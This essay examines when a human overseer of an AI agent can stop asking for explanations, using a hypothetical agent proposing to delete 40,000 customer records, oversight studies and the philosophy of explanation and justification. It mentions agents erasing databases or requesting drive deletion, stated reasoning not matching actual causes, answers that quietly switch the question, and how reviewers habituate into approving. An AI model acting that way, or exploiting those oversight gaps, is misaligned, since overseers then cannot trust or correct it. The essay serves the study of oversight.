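# When Should an AI System Stop Explaining Itself to a Human Overseer?

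## The overseer's problem and a worked example

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It is also part of ordinary office work, where AI agents (programs, usually built around a large language model, that run commands, edit files or send messages) commonly ask a user's permission before they act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity consisting of monitoring and intervening, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

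An overseer can ask the system why it plans to do something. She can then ask "why?" about the answer, and about every answer after that, but at some point she has to stop and decide. It is hard to say what makes one stopping point more reasonable than another.

### Who the overseer is, and why she asks

Here, the overseer is the person who must approve, reject or correct what an AI system does, and who knows less about the matter than the system does. A senior engineer reviewing a trainee's code usually knows more than the trainee, but when the same engineer reviews an agent's work, she has often read only a small fraction of what the agent has processed in the past hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the overseer is often also the agent's user, so she wants the task finished while she is supposed to be judging each step. They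 add that simple-looking questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be unanswerable in practice because the relevant details are lengthy, appear quickly, and are scattered across components that may change or disappear.

The overseer's most immediate reason to ask for an explanation is that she has to approve something. One of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that after a failure, people need to trace a system's reasoning to diagnose what went wrong and decide who is responsible. Anyone who plans to keep working with an agent also needs some idea of what it will do next time.

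Responsibility gives the overseer a personal stake in the answers. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make a human responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An engineer who clicks "approve" based on an answer she could not assess is in roughly that position.

### The duplicate records

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's customer database asks an engineer to approve the deletion of 40,000 records. She asks why, and the agent replies that they are duplicates. She asks how it knows, and it says that each one matches another record on email address and birth date. She asks why that is enough, and it says that it checked a sample of 500 matches and found none that was wrong. She asks why she should trust the sample, and it says that it drew the sample at random. She could then ask why she should believe that the draw was random, or that the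 agent would have recognised a wrong match.

This is an explanation chain, a series of answers in which each answer is the subject of the next "why?". The engineer could keep extending it. Philosophers call the general problem the regress of reasons.

Each of her questions is worth asking, though. Twins who share a family email address match on both fields but are two customers. The sample is decent evidence that such cases are rare, but it can't rule them out. If a fraction *p* of all the matches were wrong, the chance of drawing 500 at random and finding no error would be (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So a clean sample of 500 is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.6%, and 0.6% of 40,000 is 240 customers.

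Even that figure holds only if the method of checking was sound. If the agent checked each sampled match by comparing the email address and birth date again, it would have found no errors however many there were. An engineer would discover this flaw by asking the fifth question in the chain, and one who habitually stopped after four would miss it.

Engineers do ask such things. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, responds to deletion requests by asking "why do you want to delete this?" Even if the answer is sound, this practitioner prefers to delete things by hand, and keeps backups. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less willing to grant deletion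 than other permissions, and 23.4% would never grant it.

### Three requests in one word

When the engineer asks "why?", the question can mean at least three different things, and a good answer to one may not answer another at all.

She may want to know what caused the agent to propose this deletion. Somebody may have told it to cut storage costs, or it may have read a line in a support ticket and taken it for an order. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, further divides this kind of request into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and serve no purpose by being round, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. For the agent, the answer to "how come?" might be that a clean-up job runs every Monday, and the answer to "what for?" might be that customers should stop receiving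 every letter twice.

Or she may want a reason to believe what the system has told her. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. Some take a statement as true and ask what accounts for it, while others leave its truth open and ask for grounds to believe it. If someone says that a dead man must have had a heart attack, a listener who asks "why?" wants evidence that he had one, not an account of what causes heart disease. An explanation, then, answers "why is this so?" when both sides already accept that it is so, and a justification answers "why should I believe this?".

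Explanation and justification are easy to confuse because one sentence can serve as both. If the duplicates exist because a data import ran twice, that fact explains them and also gives the engineer some reason to believe they exist. This fits Hempel's view that any adequate explanation also supplies potential grounds for belief. A justification, however, need not be an explanation. The matching birth dates are evidence that the records are duplicates, but they did not cause the duplication. Most of the answers in the engineer's chain are justifications, although "explanation chain" remains a convenient name for the series.

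Third, when she asks "Why these records?", she may want a forecast of what the agent will do with next week's batch. For example, she may want to know whether it will also delete records in which both fields are blank, since two blanks match each other. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) treats an explanation of a machine-learning system as more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A forecast can succeed even when the other two requests fail. An engineer who has watched the agent for a month may predict its next deletion accurately without knowing what produces it or thinking it wise.

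Which request matters depends on why she is asking. To approve the deletion, she mainly needs a justification, with some forecast of the effects. To repair the agent after a bad deletion, she needs the cause. An inquiry into who was at fault would need both the cause and a record of the justification she had when she approved the deletion. Salmon (1978) warned of "endless philosophical confusion" when people fail to separate requests for scientific explanation from other questions. An engineer could make this mistake by asking what prompted the deletion, hearing a sound argument that the records are duplicates, and believing she now knows what prompted it. This risk exists with present systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

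### Why she can neither wave it through nor ask for ever

Stopping at once means approving on sight, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about what happens when people do something close to that. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. With a conventional prompt, which gives a short description of the next action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds and participants approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Another group saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. They took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. More information helped, then, but the median time more than doubled and about a third of the forbidden actions still got through. (Each version of the interface had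 only 20 participants, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

Overseers can lack information as well as time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In some, the user had switched approval off. In others, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. The engineer with the customer database may likewise see one line of a deletion command, with no mention of the 40,000 people it affects.

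Hasty deletion is risky because it may be impossible to undo. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) includes a case where an agent from the software company Replit erased databases among its examples of agents' irreversible errors.

The opposite policy, never approving until the questions run out, fails because there are always more questions, so it amounts to refusing everything. The duplicates remain, customers keep getting two copies of each letter, and the engineer is not looking at the agent's next request, which may be the dangerous one. People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent and met, partway through, one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts. They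 blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic published those numbers while arguing for an automated check to replace most prompts. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so real users may do better. And the experiment involved many separate requests, so fifty "whys" about a single request may not tire people in the same way. But the decline fits what happens outside the laboratory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, across 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure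 of code quality and could not rule this out, though they think the drop in comments points more towards habit.

Reviewers seem aware that they cannot look at everything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### The candidate rules

People do stop asking questions. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for oversight that was efficient but that they knew was imperfect, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But someone may stop only because they are tired. A stopping rule is a condition that, once met, makes it reasonable to stop asking questions.

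Gilpin and colleagues offer one in passing: a why-question has its answer "when you can no longer keep asking why". Read literally, the customer records never meet that condition, because there is always something more to ask about the sample. The main alternatives are these:

- Stop when the overseer is satisfied, meaning that she feels or reports that the explanation is good enough.
- Stop when the system has answered the question she actually had, including any alternative she had in mind, such as merging the records rather than deleting them.
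- Stop when she passes a test of understanding, for instance by predicting which of ten unfamiliar records the agent would delete.
- Stop when a further answer would cost more, in time and delay, than she can expect it to save.
- Stop at a step she can check directly, such as a claim that a single database query would confirm or refute.
- Stop when no challenge remains, so that nobody with a fair chance to object still has an objection without a reply.

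These conditions can be met at different points in a chain. An engineer in a hurry might feel satisfied when told that the records are duplicates. She could use one query to check the next answer, that they match on email address and birth date. A colleague who remembers the twins would still object.

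## What makes an answer to a why-question complete

If every answer the agent gives can prompt another "why?", it may seem that the agent has explained nothing until it has explained everything. The argument is roughly that a person can understand something new only through what she already understands, and that she understands a thing only when somebody explains it. Every explanation would then need another before it, and the engineer with the duplicate records would understand the deletion only after an infinite series of explanations.

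### Why the regress does no harm

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton argues in *What Good Is an Explanation?* that an explanation can give us understanding even if we can't explain the explanation itself. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes exactly as long to spin once on its axis as it takes to go once round the earth. This is a good explanation even for someone who doesn't know why the two periods are equal, which is a separate question. Lipton argues that understanding is not like a substance that passes from the explanation to the thing explained, so the explanation need not itself be understood. Likewise, if duplicate records exist because a data import ran twice, an engineer who knows this understands why they exist, even if nobody ever finds out why the import ran twice.

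Lipton sets three tests for any account of what understanding is. The account must allow a fact to explain something even when nobody can explain the fact itself. It must distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why, since everybody knows that the sky is sometimes blue but few people understand why. It must also allow self-evidencing explanations, in which the thing explained is an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. For example, Lipton sees a disembowelled teddy bear on the living-room floor and infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behaviour explains the mess, and the mess is the only direct evidence of the behaviour. Similarly, astronomers infer from the redshift in a galaxy's light that the galaxy is receding, and then explain the redshift by the recession. This circle is harmless because the redshift justifies belief in the recession but doesn't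 explain it.

He then applies the tests to five accounts of understanding.

| Understanding a fact means... | Separates knowing that from understanding why? | Allows explanations that are themselves unexplained? | Allows self-evidencing explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| having a good reason to believe it | No | No | No |
| finding it familiar | Yes | No | No |
| fitting it into a unified whole | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
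| seeing that it had to happen | Yes | No | Yes |
| knowing what caused it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weakest account of understanding equates it with having a good reason to believe. If an honest, expert computer adviser tells a client that his hard disc is badly fragmented, the client has an excellent reason to believe it but no explanation of why it happened.

Familiarity does better on this point, because people can know about a thing and still find it strange. But if only familiar things can explain, the moon's equal periods explain nothing to somebody who finds them baffling. Necessity runs into similar trouble if only what is itself necessary can make something else necessary. Unification may escape, since a person can fit a fact into a wider pattern without having a still wider pattern to put that one in. (The table is blunter than Lipton's argument. In his prose, several of the "no"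 entries are "unclear" or depend on how one spells out the account.)

Causation passes every test. People can know that something happened without knowing its cause, and can know its cause without knowing what caused that cause. The effect can also be their best evidence for the cause.

Lipton admits that the causal account has its own difficulties. Philosophers don't agree on what causation is, although, as the moon example shows, this need not stop anyone from using it to explain things. Some explanations also cite no causes. If someone throws a bundle of sticks spinning into the air and freezes the scene, noticeably more sticks will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal.

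The main difficulty for an overseer is that most causes of an event don't explain it. The Big Bang is one cause of a student's late essay, but citing it doesn't explain why the essay is late. Likewise, the causes of the agent's proposal include the agent's training, the electricity supply and the founding of the company. Explaining the proposal requires a way to pick out the few causes that would answer the engineer's question.

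### Topic, contrast class and relevance

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, finds that something in the question itself. An explanation, he argues, is an answer, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identifies a why-question with three things, written ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩:

- *P*, the topic, is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- *X*, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that includes *P* itself.
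- *R*, the relevance relation, is the respect in which she wants a reason.

The words of a question often leave the contrast class open. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the debate, discusses van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the alternatives are that Eve, the serpent or a goat ate it. If it is on "eat", he might have thrown the apple away or given it back, and if it is on "apple", he might have eaten a pear. "Because he was hungry" could explain why he ate the apple instead of throwing it away, but not why he chose it over a pear.

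The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. Blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and also to bring oxygen to the tissues. The first reason is relevant if the questioner meant "how come?" and the second if they meant "what for?"

A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". For it to be true, *P* and *A* must be true, every other member of *X* must be false, and *A* must bear the relation *R* to *P* and *X*. Van Fraassen takes the word "because" to signify only that *A* bears this relation.

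Not every why-question deserves an answer of this form. In van Fraassen's sense, a question arises only if the speakers' shared background knowledge implies that *P* is the one true member of the contrast class and does not imply that the question has no answer. Otherwise the proper response is to reject the question. Cani (2016) discusses a standard case in *The Pragmatics of explanation*. A small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop a disease called paresis. Doctors can explain why John got paresis and his brothers did not, since only John had syphilis. They cannot explain why John got it when most other people with untreated syphilis do not, so that question does not arise.

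Some chains of explanation can legitimately end with rejecting a why-question rather than answering it. If the agent really drew its sample of 500 matches at random, the question "why did it draw this match rather than that one?" has no answer, and the engineer loses nothing by dropping it.

When a question does arise, van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the other members of the class, and how it compares with rival answers. Both speakers already know that the topic is true, so if they used everything they know, its probability would be 1 before anyone answered. To judge how far an answer favours the topic, they have to set that knowledge aside and ask how the answer would shift the probabilities given only general theory and some of the other facts. The best possible answer, together with that reduced background, implies the topic and rules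 out every alternative. A lesser answer shifts the probabilities towards the topic.

An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's illustration, the topic and its nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090, but it lowers the rivals' probabilities so much more that the topic becomes far more probable than any of them.

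Comparing an answer with its rivals matters because a better answer can make a good-looking one irrelevant. Van Fraassen borrows an example about a university that admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why the university rejected her. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, if the agent tells the engineer that it picked certain records because they are old, that may be only because old records contain more duplicates. Age may make no difference once the agent has compared the email addresses and birth dates.

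Van Fraassen has no formula for combining these considerations into a single score, and doubts that such a formula would be worth having. He is less confident about this part of his theory than about his analysis of the question.

### The difference condition

Lipton's account of contrastive explanation is narrower and easier to apply. Under his difference condition, explaining why *P* rather than *Q* happened requires citing a cause of *P* that has no counterpart in the case where *Q* failed to happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", the logic of a controlled experiment, in which one compares two cases that are alike except that the effect occurs in only one, and looks for what else differs. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, if Jones never had syphilis. If Doe also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis can't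 explain why Smith rather than Doe has paresis, even though it still caused Smith's paresis.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed something close to this, that one should cite a cause of *P* that would not have been a cause of *Q*, had *Q* happened. Lipton tests the proposal on Lewis's own example, his visit to Monash University rather than Oxford. Suppose both universities had invited him. Monash's invitation passes Lewis's test because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it doesn't explain the choice, since Oxford had invited him too. The difference condition correctly rules out Monash's invitation as an explanation because Oxford's invitation is its counterpart.

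A real cause may make no difference to the outcome. Suppose a fox kills a rabbit in a wood full of foxes. Had that fox missed, another would probably have caught the rabbit, so the number of foxes explains the death better than that particular fox's movements do. Lipton concedes that people often find the particular fox somewhat explanatory too. Similarly, suppose a support ticket prompted an agent to propose deleting some records today, but a clean-up job would have deleted them on Monday. An engineer who traces the proposal to the ticket has found a real cause, but she may block such tickets and still lose the records to the clean-up job.

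How someone describes a cause also matters. Suppose that decayed insulation caused a fire, and that page 17 of the accident report mentions it. "Because of the event mentioned on page 17" identifies the right cause but explains nothing. Lipton suggests that a good description names the feature that made the difference. Without the decay there would have been no fire, but the fire would still have happened if the report had left the decay out. Similarly, an agent that explains a deletion by saying "because these records met the deletion criteria" doesn't name the feature of the records that made the difference.

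Lipton does not give a general definition of a "corresponding" cause or settle what to do when there are several differences, some with opposing effects. The condition is also hard to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer, kept at a constant temperature, to compare it with.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, thinks some of the confusion in this debate comes from using "rather than" for two kinds of comparison. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" compares alternatives in a single case, and only one of them can happen. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" compares two separate cases, and both men could have fallen ill. On Gijsbers's analysis, answering the second kind of question takes two explanations that use the same generalisation.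 Smith got paresis because he had syphilis, and Jones escaped it because he did not have syphilis.

### Stopping at the difference

Together, these accounts imply that a questioner should stop asking for an explanation once a true answer shows why the fact is true rather than the alternative they asked about.

Suppose the agent first flagged 60,000 records as possible duplicates and then proposed to delete 40,000 of them. The engineer asks, "Why these 40,000 and not all 60,000?" The agent replies that each of the 40,000 matches another record on both email address and birth date, while the other 20,000 match only on email address. If that is true and is why the agent chose them, the answer is complete. It accounts for both groups by one principle, as Gijsbers would require. The engineer can still ask why the agent requires two matching fields, just as an astronomer can ask why the moon's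 two periods are equal. But that is a new question, and she already understands why the agent chose these records over the others.

"Why delete?" has no such end point. Lipton explains that asking what made the difference between an event happening and not happening means asking how the past would have been different if it had not happened, and that there are usually too many ways for an event not to happen. The agent might have merged the records, archived them, asked one of the engineer's colleagues or crashed, and each of these would have had a different history. The question doesn't specify how many of these alternatives an answer has to cover.

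Naming a contrast makes a why-question more manageable because it replaces the whole range of alternatives with a definite one. If the contrast is between two actual cases, it also holds fixed everything they have in common. Lipton calls the result "sufficiency on the cheap", because the answer only has to supply what was missing from the shared background. Gijsbers describes the same benefit as a licence to take some things for granted. Someone who hates the theatre, and whose friend knows it, can't explain going to see *Jumpers* by saying that he prefers contemporary plays to old ones, since the friend will still wonder why he went to a play at all. But if the friend asks why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, the preference is a good answer, because he can take it for granted that he was going to one or the other.

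A longer answer can be less useful. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God hands him a full derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the listed causes would also contribute to the car running normally, so removing one might just stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a complete log of an agent's steps might not help an engineer repair the agent after a bad deletion, because most of those steps would also appear in the log of a good deletion.

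The stopping rule applies only to explanations. It requires the agent's answer to be true but doesn't help the engineer find out whether it is. For that she needs a justification, and justifications can also regress, since each one may need to be justified in turn.

### Could anything count as relevant?

One objection to van Fraassen's account is that if the context of a conversation decides what is relevant, it might make anything relevant to anything. The same objection could undermine the rule.

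Van Fraassen more or less raises the question with a story. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower casts its shadow over the terrace at tea-time. His host, the Chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since her birth, and the tower's height and the sun's position determine the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and that the tower had to be so high because he vowed its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love at every sunset.

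The story concerns the direction of explanation. If a tower has height *h* and the sun stands at an angle *α* above the horizon, the shadow has length *l* = *h*/tan *α*. One can calculate *l* from *h*, or *h* from *l*. Yet the height of a tower seems to explain the length of its shadow, and never the other way round. Van Fraassen claims that the shadow does explain the height in the maid's story, and that the direction of explanation therefore depends on context.

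Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, replies that the story does not address the puzzle, which was why the shadow itself, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics cannot explain the tower's height. They can't explain it in the maid's version either. In that version, the Chevalier's wish for a shadow of a certain length explains the height, together with his success in building what he planned. His wish came before the tower and helped to cause it. This seems right to methodical readers on both sides. Even Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the original puzzle, and credits him with reinterpreting it.

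More generally, Kitcher objects that van Fraassen puts no limits on *R*. Let *A* and *B* be any two true statements, for example "the company moved office in March" and "the agent proposes to delete these records". Let the contrast class *X* contain just *B* and its denial, and let *R* be {⟨*A*, ⟨*B*, *X*⟩⟩}, the relation that holds only between *A* and the pair ⟨*B*, *X*⟩. The question ⟨*B*, *X*, *R*⟩ satisfies van Fraassen's definition, and its only direct answer is that the agent proposes to delete the records because the company moved office in March. The same construction works for any two truths, so on van Fraassen's account any truth can explain any other.

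In Salmon's less artificial example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and takes the relevance relation to be the influence of the stars. An astrologer answers with a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth. Salmon argues that this answer earns the highest marks under van Fraassen's criteria. Astronomical records make the description practically certain. The astrologer's theory implies that Kennedy would die on that day, so the answer strongly favours the topic. And according to astrology, no rival answer can do better.

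In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1997, first published 1987) turn this into a dilemma. Either van Fraassen accepts a theory on which anything can count as an explanation, or he restricts relevance and has to admit that good explanations have some objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he would not want to do as an empiricist.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, answer that van Fraassen had restricted relevance all along. Elsewhere in his book, he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits which factors can be relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among them. On this reading, people who accept present-day science reject the astrological question before anyone scores the answers. Cani similarly argues that Kitcher's artificial relation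 could not come up in a real conversation, since speakers draw their relevance relations from theories they share. Salmon knew the passage about scientific relevance, but objected that it is an informal remark and that the formal theory contains no such restriction.

The reply seems a fair reading of van Fraassen to members of either camp who take the informal remarks as part of the theory. But Lloyd and Anderson spell out a consequence that is awkward for an overseer. People can reject a supposed kind of relevance only if theories that they justifiably accept rule it out. In their example, Dick wants to dismiss a question about how smoking history explains a case of lung cancer, but he can't do so on the word of his tarot reader. Unless he has a scientific basis for ruling smoking out, he can say only that he doesn't know the answer. By the same reasoning, someone with no scientific grounds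 for excluding the influence of the stars shouldn't reject the astrological question. A person who knows less is therefore entitled to reject fewer questions, which leaves an overseer in a weak position.

Kitcher proposes keeping van Fraassen's analysis of questions and adding a proper account of which relevance relations are genuine. The difference condition provides part of that account. It rules out the office move as an explanation, because the company moved office for the 20,000 records the agent spared as much as for the 40,000 it selected. The engineer can see this without a theory of the agent. The condition also requires a cause, so a real difference between the two groups doesn't count if it had no effect on the agent's choice. Perhaps most of the 40,000 records have even identification numbers. To find out whether that mattered, she could change only the numbers on copies of a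 few records and see whether the agent still selects them. This is Mill's method again, and it is unusually easy to apply to software.

### Who picks the contrast?

A more serious weakness is that the rule ends the chain once the agent has answered the question asked, which may be the wrong question even if the answer is true, causal and relevant.

The twins with the shared email address, for instance, are among the 40,000. A complete and correct answer to "Why these 40,000 and not all 60,000?" would not lead the engineer to them. By comparing the two groups, she has held fixed whatever they have in common, including the assumption that some of the flagged records should be deleted. Lipton counts it as an advantage that contrastive questions hold fixed every similarity between two cases, even those the questioner does not know about. This is usually an advantage for someone trying to understand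 a famine or a disease, but when someone is deciding whether to approve a deletion, the mistake may lie in a similarity they have not noticed.

Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both may be right, because they are answering different questions. The peasant is explaining why there is famine this year and not in other years, when reserves were no better. The official is explaining why there is famine in India and not in other countries that also had a drought. A minister responsible for food reserves would prefer to answer the first question, because the answer is the drought and not the government's failure.

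An explainer can also switch the contrast without saying so. Kitcher mentions the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that is where the money is. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. The switch is funny because it is obvious. It would be harder to notice if the engineer asked "why delete these?" and the agent replied that it had spared 20,000 doubtful records and selected only those that matched on both fields. That reply answers a question about which records to delete, when she may have been asking whether to delete any, yet it sounds responsive and even cautious. The agent need not intend to mislead her, because her question left the contrast open and any answer has to assume one.

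A contrast may also contain a false assumption. Gijsbers imagines asking why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear when Adam had planned to eat both and started with the apple because it was nearer. A correct reply must first correct that assumption. Suppose the agent plans to delete the other 20,000 records tomorrow, and took these first because they match on two fields and the others on one. If asked "why these and not all 60,000?", it could truthfully cite that difference, but the engineer would then believe that the others were safe.

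The best protection is probably for the overseer to base her contrasts on the decision she faces, and to choose them before she reads the agent's explanation. She can approve the deletion, reject it or change it, and each alternative to approval gives her a question to ask. Why delete these records rather than leave them alone? Why delete them rather than merge them? Why delete every record that matches on two fields, rather than only those whose first names also match? An honest answer to the last question would reveal that the agent never compared first names, which would lead her to the twins. The list is finite, so the rule still ends the questioning, but only after the agent has addressed the options she could actually choose.

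This works only as well as her list of options. She has to think of the alternatives herself, and because she knows less than the agent, she may miss some. An engineer who has never heard of soft deletion, which hides a record from users while keeping it in the database, will not ask why the agent decided against it. She could ask the agent which alternatives it considered, or have it argue both for and against its proposal, as some experimenters have had AI systems do. Either might help, but the agent would again be choosing some of the alternatives.

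## The regress of reasons for belief

The engineer also asks why she should believe what the agent tells her, and here the regress is harder to dismiss. Lipton argued that an explanation can give understanding even when nobody can explain it in turn. Reasons for belief don't seem to work that way, because a reason that nobody has any reason to believe seems to support nothing. Suppose the agent claims that the records are duplicates because it checked 500 matches and found no errors, but it has no grounds for saying that it checked them, perhaps because no such check ever ran. The engineer then has no more reason to believe the records are duplicates than she had before she asked.

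The regress arises from what Comesaña and Klein (2026), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Skepticism*, call the principle of inferential justification. If someone is justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, she must also be justified in believing the other. The principle applies again to the second belief, and to whatever supports it.

An infinite series is not a fault in itself. Few people worry that every whole number has a successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* says that whether a regress counts against a theory can depend on what someone wanted from it. For example, one theory holds that "the apple is red" means that the apple is bound to the property of redness. This doesn't help a person who finds that use of "is" mysterious, because every further sentence of the theory uses it again. It may still help someone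 who understands the word and only wants to know what feature of the world makes such sentences true.

Similarly, one more report from the agent can settle the engineer's doubt about the records if she already has some grounds for trusting its reports, but not if she doubts the reports themselves, because she would have the same reason to doubt the new one.

### Agrippa's trilemma

The classic form of the problem comes from the ancient sceptics. Sextus Empiricus described three arguments that a later writer credited to Agrippa. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) quote his account in *The Regress Problem*. If every source of conviction needs another, there is "no point from which to begin to establish anything". If the speaker stops and assumes something, he has not established it. And if two claims each need the other's support, neither can establish the other.

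The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs roughly as follows:

1. A justified belief is either basic, which means that it does not owe its justification to other beliefs, or inferential, which means that it does, at least in part.
2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
3. So every justified belief owes its justification to its place in a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain goes on for ever, contains a circle, or contains a belief that is not justified.
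5. An endless chain justifies nothing.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing.
7. A chain that contains an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 4 lists every shape a chain can have once step 2 has ruled out basic beliefs. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 2, 5, 6 or 7, and philosophers have tried all four.

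The agent's answers could take any of the three forms. It could keep giving new reasons. It could say that matching on two fields is enough because the 500 sampled matches were all correct, and that they were correct because they matched on two fields. Or it could say that the random number generator works and give no further reason.

The sceptic can also challenge any stopping rule by asking the engineer why she stops at this reason and not at another. If she can answer, she has given a further reason and has not really stopped. If she can't, her choice is arbitrary.

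This argument seems to confuse reasons to stop asking questions with reasons to believe the last answer, which are not always the same. The engineer might stop because the company has a full backup and a mistake would mean losing an hour's work. The backup has nothing to do with whether the sample was random, so it adds no link to the chain. A rule that lets her stop for this kind of reason can justify what she does, but it doesn't change how well supported her belief about the records is.

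The sceptics advised suspending judgement and living by appearances and custom. Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain that, on this view, it is acceptable to take a neighbour's word for something and act on it, provided one doesn't claim to know that it is true. This advice doesn't help an overseer much. She has to approve or refuse whether or not she suspends judgement, and approving by custom is close to what reviewers gradually start doing after a long run of requests. The sceptical argument also applies equally to every belief, so she can't use it to judge which of two deletions has the better support.

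### Stopping at a foundation

Foundationalists reject step 2. Aristotle complained about people who want a reason for everything, because "the starting-point of demonstration is not demonstration". Most modern foundationalists find their starting points in experience. Someone who sees a tomato in good light believes it is there without inferring this from her other beliefs, and seeing it seems to be enough to justify her belief.

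Foundationalists disagree about how much an experience justifies. Traditional foundationalists say it justifies only beliefs about the experience itself, such as "I seem to see a tomato", because one can hardly be wrong about those. Moderate foundationalists say it can also justify "there is a tomato", and accept that this belief will sometimes be false. An engineer who runs a query faces the same choice between "the screen shows 40,000" and "40,000 records match". She is less likely to be wrong about the first, but she can't do much with it.

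A similar dispute concerns how foundational beliefs can justify other beliefs. If every step had to be deductively valid, no sample could justify a belief about the other 39,500 records. An overseer therefore needs the more permissive view, which also accepts good inductive evidence.

The main objection to foundationalism is that somebody can still ask why an experience justifies a particular belief. Some foundationalists reply that there is no deeper explanation. Internalists appeal to facts about the person, such as what she would accept after deep reflection. Externalists say the experience must be reliably connected to the truth, whether or not she can tell. On this view, a reading from a reliable database tool justifies the engineer's belief even if she knows nothing about the tool. But if the agent has altered the tool, she has lost her justification, even though her screen looks the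 same.

A foundationalist overseer would stop at a claim she can establish without taking the agent's word for it. This is probably the most natural rule, although it leaves open why that claim supports what the agent built on it (Lewis Carroll made a separate regress out of that question). In practice, the claims she can check herself are often not the ones in doubt. She can run a query to confirm that two records share an email address and a birth date, but this doesn't establish that they belong to one person, since the twins' records would also match.

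### Stopping when everything fits

Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another and that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs. They reject the picture of a chain, in which support runs in one direction and each belief must be justified separately. A more coherent system is better justified, and many coherentists judge coherence largely by how well the parts of the system explain each other.

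People do reason like this. Suppose that, according to the import log, a job ran twice one night in March, most of the suspect records date from that night, and complaints about double letters began in April. None of these facts would prove much alone, but together they fit a single explanation, and each makes the others less surprising.

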